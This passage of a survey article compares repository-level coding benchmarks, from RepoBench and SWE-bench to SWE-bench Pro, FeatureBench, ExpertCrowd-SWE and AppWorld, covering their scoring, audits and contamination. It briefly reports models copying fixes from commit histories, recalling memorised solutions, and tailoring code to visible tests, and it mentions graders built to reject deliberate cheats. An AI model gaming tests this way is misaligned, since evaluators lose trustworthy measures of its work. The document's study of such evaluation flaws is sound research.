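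PolyCodeEval also measures how much agents gain from being able to search the repository. In the file tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 55.3% of files correctly from a prompt alone and 76.7% through the Codex agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit in the same way, completing 57.3% from a prompt and 56.7% through Claude Code. However, Claude Code produced no usable result on 20 of the 150 files, in some cases because it exceeded a ten-minute limit, so the comparison is partly a test of speed.

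### Completion since the arrival of agents

RepoBench treats retrieval as a separate component that prepares the prompt, whereas agents do their own searching and can read a file, follow an import and search again. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) contrasts its own setup, which gives agents a copy of the repository and their usual tools, with CrossCodeEval and RepoExec, where the relevant code is selected in advance. Much of the attention has moved to tasks such as issue repair, where the model also has to work out which lines to change.

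Researchers still use completion benchmarks to study completion itself. *CARET* (2026), from October, evaluates a line-completion method on CrossCodeEval and RepoEval, another benchmark from 2023. In November, *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) drew 32,000 examples from RepoBench and kept its three kinds of line. Completion research has also borrowed some ideas from coding agents. *Better Call Grep* (2026) uses CrossCodeEval to study plain keyword search, a common tool of these agents, as the retrieval step.

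Code editors still need suggestions within a fraction of a second, which an agent that spends minutes exploring can't provide. In *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a new model correctly predicts the rest of a partly finished edit 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a conventional model, but takes 145 milliseconds instead of 403. That may well be the better trade-off for someone who is typing.

That task belongs to next-edit prediction, which grew out of code completion. The model sees what the programmer has just changed and predicts the next change, which may be elsewhere in the file or in another file. For example, after a programmer renames a function, the next edit is probably at a place that calls it. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) takes its examples from real sequences of edits and compares text instead of running the code, because the repositories are hard to run. It checks whether the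 model made the right edit and, more leniently, whether it edited the right place. In *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026), the best model's first suggestion matched the programmer's edit exactly in 48.0% of cases, and one of its first ten did so in just over 57%.

Next-edit prediction uses some of the history that RepoBench lacks. *RepoSim* (2024), which simulates a programmer accepting or rejecting suggestions, found that adding recent edits to the prompt significantly improved completions. Most research on repository completion works from a single snapshot of the code, as *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) points out.

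### Nothing depends on the completed line

In RepoBench, a programmer wrote the code around the missing line. If a model gets the line wrong, the scorer records the error and discards the line, and the next example also starts from original code. Function benchmarks such as HumanEval keep the model's code only long enough to run the tests. A bad choice therefore has no later consequences in either kind of benchmark, unlike in BOBA-Bench, where an agent builds on its own code over many requests.

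The duplicated helpers that Le Hai and colleagues found could cause trouble when the code is changed later. Suppose a model completes the invoice export with its own copy of `format_date` instead of importing the existing one. The dates are correct and the tests pass. If the accountants later ask for year-month-day dates, an agent that changes only the original `format_date` will leave the export in the old format.

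## SWE-bench: repairing a repository from an issue report

In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or feature request from a real software project and has to change the project's code to resolve it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew the 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. Unlike in RepoBench, the model first has to find the place to edit, in codebases that average 438,000 lines.

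### From a merged fix to a task

Open-source projects on GitHub mostly handle problems in the same way. A user describes the problem in an issue. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and usually to the tests. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, review the pull request, often ask for revisions, and merge it into the main codebase when they are satisfied. Jimenez and colleagues turned this history into tasks in five steps:

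1. They collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. This left 11,407.
2. For each one, they took the codebase as it stood just before the fix. This is the starting state.
3. They split the pull request by file. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference solution.
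4. They wrote the task description by joining the issue's title and text with any comments posted before the developer's first version of the fix. Later comments might have given the solution away.
5. They ran the tests with and without the reference solution, and dropped every task in which the project failed to install or no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests call a function that only the reference solution introduces, since a model can't guess its name. The remaining 2,294 tasks form the benchmark.

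The model's answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. To grade it, the test program restores the starting code, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch is too badly formatted to apply, the program tries to repair it. The task counts as failed if the repair doesn't work.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Let C be the codebase before the fix, δ the reference solution, and T all the tests in the files that the pull request's test changes touched. The two sets of tests that decide the grade are

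F2P = {t in T : t fails on C and passes on C + δ}

P2P = {t in T : t passes on C and passes on C + δ}.

A model's patch p resolves the task if every test in both sets passes on C + p. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests catch regressions. A test that doesn't run counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as a patch that does nothing.

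The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests give decent protection against regressions, but T covers only the test files that the original developer edited. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point to a study that ran the whole test suite and found regressions that T had missed.

One of the tasks, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from comments in source code. One of its extensions has a setting, `napoleon_use_param`, that affects how the documentation lists a function's parameters. A user reported that the "Other Parameters" section came out in the wrong format when the setting was on. In the reference solution, the function that formats this section checks the setting and, if it is on, formats the section like the ordinary parameters.

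SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. This would suit the user who filed the report, but not people who have the setting off. One of the hidden tests builds documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. That test failed, so the task counted as unresolved.

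### The first scores and SWE-bench Verified

In the 2023 experiments, each model received the issue and files selected by a keyword search, then wrote its patch in one go rather than working as an agent. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. Poor search results were part of the problem. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the needed files in almost half the tasks. But even when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that the reference solution changes, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%. Cutting those files down to the code around the relevant lines raised this to 5.9%.

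By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI, which wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could work autonomously, suspected that some of the unresolved tasks were impossible. One example is scikit-learn-14520. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. The project's developers added a warning that the setting was unused and would be removed in a later version, rather than making the setting work, which is the more obvious repair. They settled the warning's wording in a discussion on the pull request. The hidden test requires that exact wording, which the agent cannot know.

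To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task on whether the issue was clear enough and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three had a serious objection. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks.

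GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Verified contains fewer long tasks, which explains some of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the review had mainly removed impossible tasks.

Most of the tasks in Verified need only a small fix. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, combined the reviewers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need with the size of the reference solutions:

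| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The median solution has 4 lines, according to Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* (2025). The time estimates may be too low. Engineers who tried four tasks from the shortest category took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, but four tasks are too few to conclude much from, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

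The collection method favours small fixes. A pull request that closes an issue and includes its own tests is likely to be a contained bug fix, and human reviewers then removed issues that were unclear without more context. As a result, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests. Nearly half come from Django. Verified therefore tests skill at small, clearly described repairs in a few well-known projects, and a high score is good evidence of that skill.

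### Scores above 90%

Scores on Verified rose quickly in 2025 and then seemed to level off. The best reported score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 13 points more than its Claude Opus 4.6 had scored. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter who had used the scores to estimate how long a task models could handle wrote that he hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible. The website Agentpedia lists Anthropic's figures from June 2026 as 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, each averaged over five trials.

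Some differences between published scores come from the harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one harness and 70.2% with a custom one. Brand and Denain report 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 in Epoch AI's harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another. These gaps are larger than those between most leading models in 2026.

A tester also has to prevent the agent from finding the answers. A copy of a repository normally includes its full history, which for these tasks can contain the human fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group deletes all history after the original issue and blocks network access in its own runs.

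### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026, OpenAI was investigating whether the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified were caused by the models or by the benchmark. It published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they flagged. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

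- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. In pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution with a different function name fails. This is the kind of task that Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked behaviour the description never asked for. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library. The task description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
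- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even so, 16% is well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. They examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and found 14 invalid.

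The audit would also have missed the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept a wrong solution. Models pass such tasks easily, so these tasks are unlikely to be among those o3 kept failing.

### Fixes from memory

OpenAI's other finding was that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying out different prompts to draw out details that they could only know from memory. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks:

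- Gemini 3 Flash received nothing but the identifier of a Django task, django-11099. It described the problem, a check on usernames that wrongly accepted a line break at the end, and wrote out the corrected pattern.
- GPT-5.2 received part of the description of django-11451 and recalled the new condition in the fix word for word. It put the condition a few lines too early, though, where it would block some valid logins.
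- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment from an Astropy task. The real fix deleted those lines, so this shows that the model remembered the old code, and is weaker evidence that it remembered the fix.

These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. An experiment described by Prathifkumar et al. (2025) also suggests recall: o3 had to name the faulty file from the issue text alone, and was right 76% of the time. Some of these answers may have come from the issue text itself, since users sometimes name the code they suspect, as in the Sphinx issue.

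Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, rejects the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) argues that the first scores would not have been close to 0% if models had memorised the answers. This is a good argument about the models of 2023, most of which did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of that year. It is weaker for models from 2026, which are larger and were trained after the tasks and their solutions had been public for years. Jimenez and colleagues planned for this problem by making it easy to add new issues, but the 500 tasks in Verified have stayed the same since 2024.

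The high scores suggest that memory plays some part. If the 82 faulty tasks were really impossible, no model could score above about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* noticed the same discrepancy and concluded that these tasks must be solvable.

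A model can solve these tasks in at least two ways. It might predict what a project's developers would do from their habits, or it might reproduce what they did from its training data. OpenAI found an example of the second in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so passing a task like this is more a sign of contamination than of skill.

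### Saturation and audit trails

In the same Hacker News discussion in April 2026, Press agreed that Verified was saturated, at 93.9%, but said that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that his team was already building new kinds. He added that anyone who hasn't reached that score still has room to improve on the benchmark.

Press and OpenAI agree that Verified no longer separates the best models, but they give different reasons, and the reason affects how to read older results. If the benchmark is merely saturated, a rise from 50% to 70% in 2025 reflected greater skill at resolving issues. If contamination contributed, some of that rise came from better memory of the tasks, though the published evidence isn't enough to say how much.

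In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that no leaderboard should be without an audit trail. The November 2026 essay is due to appear in *Communications of the ACM*. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it should have a separate score. The same should apply to the internal benchmarks that companies cite when they launch models, which outsiders can't check.

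His main example is OpenAI's conduct. In February 2026 the company recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and in July it withdrew the recommendation after finding faults there too. Both times, it published its conclusions but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't compute a model's score on only the tasks that OpenAI found no fault with. They can only work out bounds, such as the figure of at least 50 faulty tasks above.

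If the public audit trail listed the unstated details that hidden tests require, people could use it to train models to pass those tests, or it could end up in training data by accident. The proposal could avoid most of this risk by publishing only the identifiers of the faulty tasks, which would still allow a second score.

Companies still report results on the benchmark. Anthropic included them in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which was published after OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic had already noted when it released Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks flagged some of the problems.

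### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch can pass all the tests even though the project's maintainers would reject it. To find out how often this happens, the AI evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed, and reported the results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 Verified tasks. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. They didn't know whether a patch came from a model or a person, although they may sometimes have guessed. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

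Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with a 34% acceptance rate an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could easily be ten points higher or lower than 68%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But there was a gap in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

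Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could in principle catch the first two. Quality is harder to test for, and much of the change between models showed up there. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more failed only on quality.

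METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because most tasks in Verified are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference robust. It is much less confident about whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test results, but the effect is smaller and not statistically significant when only the best models of their time are compared.

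The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

### After the verdict

In real projects, developers usually revise a patch after a request for changes. In SWE-bench, the agent never receives such a request. The test program grades the patch, removes it and loads the starting code for the next task, even if that task comes from the same project. This means the agent never has to fix a bug in a project that contains fixes the agent made earlier. For example, all 850 Django tasks in the full benchmark start from code that Django's developers wrote.

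The pass-to-pass tests therefore check only behaviour that people had built and written tests for before the agent started work. In the invoice example, they could catch the agent that shifts the due dates, but not the monthly totals that break at a later request.

Like HumanEval, SWE-bench gives full marks to any patch that passes the tests, regardless of how well it is designed. When Jimenez and colleagues compared patches by hand, they found that the early models tended to solve exactly the reported problem, with little regard for the rest of the codebase. Many of the human solutions also improved the code's structure and addressed possible future problems. Claude 2's patches averaged 20 lines, while the human solutions to the same tasks averaged 44.

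The format also leaves out most of the conversation between developers. Jimenez and colleagues cut it off at the first version of the fix because later comments can contain the answer. They stored some early suggestions in a separate field, `hints_text`, but didn't show them to the models. In its July audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI traced many faulty tasks to such discussions. Maintainers and contributors had often worked out a change in long exchanges, so the original issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

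In scikit-learn, for example, a user reported that the `copy` setting did nothing, and the developers eventually decided to require a warning with a particular wording. A contributor in that discussion could have changed course along the way, but the agent gets only the first message, and the tests check for what the developers decided at the end. OpenAI's reviewers removed tasks like this, which made the benchmark fairer but also took out cases in which the requirements had changed during the work.

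## SWE-bench Pro: larger changes from a clean start

SWE-bench Pro applies the SWE-bench format to larger changes. An agent still receives a codebase and a task description, and hidden tests check its patch. The data company Scale AI released the benchmark in September 2025, partly because SWE-bench Verified has many tiny tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of its 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro tasks require changing at least ten, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

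### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in three sets:

- The **public set** has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Anyone can download it.
- The **held-out set** has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps it private, so that it can later check whether models do suspiciously well on the public set.
- The **commercial set** has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. The code stays private, but the scores are public.

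The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect these licences to keep the code out of commercial training data. But they are only a legal deterrent, since the code is still on the public web.

The task descriptions are much more detailed than the GitHub issues in SWE-bench. One task comes from Open Library, a project to build a web page for every published book. Its import tool, BookWorm, gets book data mainly from Amazon and one other database, and often finds nothing for newer books. The problem statement asks for Google Books as a fallback. A list of requirements then gives details, such as that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several results for one book number. If the tests call new functions,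 a third part, the interface, gives their names, inputs and locations, so an agent doesn't have to guess a name, unlike in the pylint task that OpenAI criticised in SWE-bench Verified.

Without the requirements and the interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent doesn't know the expected details. That probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also make the work easier. The requirements for the Open Library task name four of the files to edit, and finding the right files is a large part of an ordinary SWE-bench task.

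People wrote the requirements with access to the finished code and its tests, so the agent's first message contains decisions that the original developers may have made only halfway through the work.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the rise. It matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, in runs cut off after 50 steps or $2. Their main results are much higher, with the same step limit but no mention of a spending limit. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% in the runs with the $2 limit and 41.8% in the main ones, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the rise is still fast, at 37 points instead of 57.

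The 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure from June 2026. R&D World (2026), which compiled scores from the companies' documents, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3%, Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. (The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives the 80.3% to Fable 5, which shares its base model with Mythos 5.)

The commercial set was harder for 2025 models. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 17.8%, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of company codebases. Memorization could also contribute, since models may have trained on the public projects but are very unlikely to have seen the startups' code.

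### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. On 8 July, it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's public set and withdrew the recommendation (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

An automated filter first compared each task's description and tests with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

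- In the agent-assisted review, Codex agents ran the tests, read the repository and studied failed attempts. Access to the repository mattered because a vague description can be fair if the surrounding code makes the intention clear. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
- In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

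The reviewers sorted the faults into four kinds:

1. Overly strict tests require details of one particular implementation that the description doesn't mention.
2. Underspecified descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests check and that the agent can't reasonably infer.
3. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
4. Misleading descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

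The February audit had found the first two kinds under other names but was unlikely to catch the third. This time, the two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers saw them as the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

OpenAI estimates from the two reviews that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February. The estimate could be too low, since nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely. It could also be somewhat too high if engineers were quicker to find fault with tasks they knew a filter had flagged.

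With a score of 80.3%, Claude Mythos 5 failed only about 144 tasks, fewer than the number judged broken in either review. Lax tests explain part of the discrepancy, because they make a task easier to pass. But even without the tasks whose main fault is lax tests, about 170 broken tasks remain in the agent-assisted review and 180 in the human one. The model must therefore have passed at least 25 to 35 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair or misleading. As on SWE-bench Verified, it could have done so by inferring the missing details or remembering the fix.

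The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later commits.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models, and the field seems to be moving that way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) lists seven repository and agent benchmarks that dominate the year's model releases. The list includes DeepSWE, whose tasks are newly written, but not SWE-bench Pro.

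### Rebuilding a feature or a whole release

Two other benchmarks still take their tasks from existing projects but make them much larger. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, remove a working feature from a project and have the agent rebuild it. They do this in three steps:

1. They run the feature's tests and a sample of the project's other tests, and record which functions call which.
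2. A language model picks out the functions that the feature's tests are really about. Starting from these, a program follows the recorded calls. It keeps every function that the other tests also use and removes the rest.
3. They check that the reduced project fails the feature's tests but passes the others, and that it passes both once the removed code is back.

The feature's tests then serve as fail-to-pass tests and the others as pass-to-pass tests. Since the method doesn't depend on any single pull request, it can produce a task from a feature built over many pull requests.

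FeatureBench has 200 tasks from 24 Python projects. In most of them, a feature's code has been removed from an existing project, an average of 790 lines across 16 files, and the agent has to add the feature back. In the others, it has to write the feature from scratch. In the original results, from early 2026, GPT-5.1-Codex solved the most tasks (12.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (11.0%). Both passed a little over 40% of the fail-to-pass tests in an average task, so they often built a good part of the feature. But each task has about 63 of these tests, and an agent has to pass all of them to solve the task.

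Zhou and colleagues also showed agents the tests for 30 of the tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex rose from 20% to 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 10% to 60%. These models could evidently write several hundred lines of code that worked together when they could see exactly what the tests checked. The higher scores probably overstate their skill, since an agent can tailor its code to tests it can see. Still, this suggests the size of the change was not the main obstacle in many of these tasks.

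Each task in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) covers everything that changed between two releases of a project. The agent gets the older version's code, the newer version's release notes, and the text of any issues and pull requests that the notes link to. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. On average, the reference solution changes 611 lines in 21 files, and each task has 874 tests.

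A task counts as resolved only if all its tests pass. Le and colleagues add a softer score, the fix rate:

fix rate = (fail-to-pass tests that pass) / (all fail-to-pass tests), if every pass-to-pass test passes; otherwise 0.

An agent that gets 60 of 80 new tests to pass without breaking any old tests scores 0.75. If it breaks even one, it scores 0.

GPT-5.2 resolved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO. In Le and colleagues' results table, GLM-4.7 resolved 39.6% of SWE-EVO, or 19 of its 48 tasks, with the SWE-agent harness and two tasks with OpenHands, though the paper calls GPT-5.4's 25% the best result. SWE-EVO has too few tasks, and its results differ too much between harnesses, to rank models with similar scores, though it can still show that whole releases are hard.

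The hardest tasks combined the most work. About 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness, and these linked to an average of 15 pull requests, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group.

### Tasks that engineers wrote from scratch

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that the changes were written for the benchmark and never submitted to the projects, so an agent can't find the solutions in a project's history. A hand-written program checks how the agent's software behaves, regardless of how the agent implemented it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* contrasts this with SWE-bench, which uses the tests that came with an existing fix.

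Each model tries every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% in early October 2026. They take this as a sign that even the newer benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well.

Their own benchmark, from November 2026, has 100 tasks in 87 projects. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote each task for a codebase they knew well. The median description has only 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Toptal keeps 76 of the tasks private.

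The grading gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria, most of them automated checks of what the software does, with weights that add up to 1. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to score well. There can also be gates, such as a rule against editing the project's existing tests. If c is the score on each criterion and w its weight, a run scores

- 0, if it fails a gate;
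- the sum of w × c, but no more than a fixed cap such as 0.6, if it fails a blocker;
- the sum of w × c otherwise.

An agent that meets criteria worth 0.9 but fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.6 therefore scores 0.6. Before a task is used, the reference solution must score exactly 1 and the unchanged code must score 0. Many tasks also come with deliberate cheats that the grader must reject and alternative solutions that it must accept.

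Each model attempted every task five times:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Median steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 166 |
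| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 73 |

The 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 is an average of partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the 72.3% on DeepSWE, which counts complete successes. The 26.6% of runs that earned full credit is a closer comparison. Part of the difference arises because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks for being hard for current models.

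Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is not statistically significant, and it also depends on how runs that hit a limit are scored. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSWE counts timeouts as failures. Counting those 27 runs as failures would have lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by roughly three points, which is most of its lead.

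### Whether long tasks measure work over time

These benchmarks are often called "long-horizon". Deng and colleagues write that their tasks may take a professional hours to days, and Le and colleagues present SWE-EVO as a test of how agents develop software over many iterations. Some benchmarks set much larger tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, with up to 20 hours allowed for each. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), attempts used an average of 27 million tokens, and the leading agents at the time solved fewer than 30% of the 20 tasks.

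Long tasks test an agent's ability to deal with its own earlier decisions, which persistent work also requires. An agent that spends 20 hours on a program has to keep working with the file layout it chose in the first hour. Vrdoljak and colleagues told their task writers that early decisions with later consequences were a good source of difficulty.

But a long task still gives the agent every requirement at the start. Suppose the original request for the invoice export had already included monthly totals and year-month-day dates. An agent that reads the month from fixed positions in the date text would choose the right positions for that format and get full marks. The shortcut causes trouble only when the format changes after the agent has written the code, which can't happen if the requests are combined into one longer task.

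The length of a task also depends on the model. On the same ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, though they scored similarly. A benchmark that is long-horizon for one model may therefore be fairly short for another, while the number of requests is the same for both.

Like SWE-bench, all of these benchmarks start every task from code that people prepared. FeatureBench is the strongest example, because in most of its tasks the project's developers designed the starting code around the missing feature. All of these benchmarks also grade only the finished work. The partial credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE measures how much of a change works, but not whether some of it worked earlier and then broke.

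Le and colleagues decided against splitting each release into a series of pull requests. They argue that splitting would give the agent clearer guidance and make the benchmark more like repeated repair of single issues. That is right if every request starts from the developers' code. If the agent instead continued from its own code, as in BOBA-Bench, each request would be smaller, but the agent's earlier mistakes would stay in the project. Splitting a release could then make it easier or harder, and SWE-EVO doesn't test which, because its agents receive each release whole.

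## AppWorld: programs that act on simulated accounts

AppWorld is an environment-level benchmark in which an agent does everyday errands, such as ordering something from Amazon, by writing short Python programs. Harsh Trivedi and colleagues presented it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2024. AppWorld's tests check only what the programs did to the user's accounts, whereas in SWE-bench and its successors the code is the end product.

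### Nine apps and a hundred people

The benchmark contains working imitations of nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. An agent operates them through 457 APIs, functions that a program can call to do things like search for a product or send an email. Two helper apps supply the user's details, such as passwords, and the documentation for these functions. About 100 invented people have accounts containing their messages, payments and playlists. Some are relatives or roommates, so a request can mention "my brother" and the agent must find out who that is. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that improve with experience, the average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 different APIs, and the largest involves 26 APIs.

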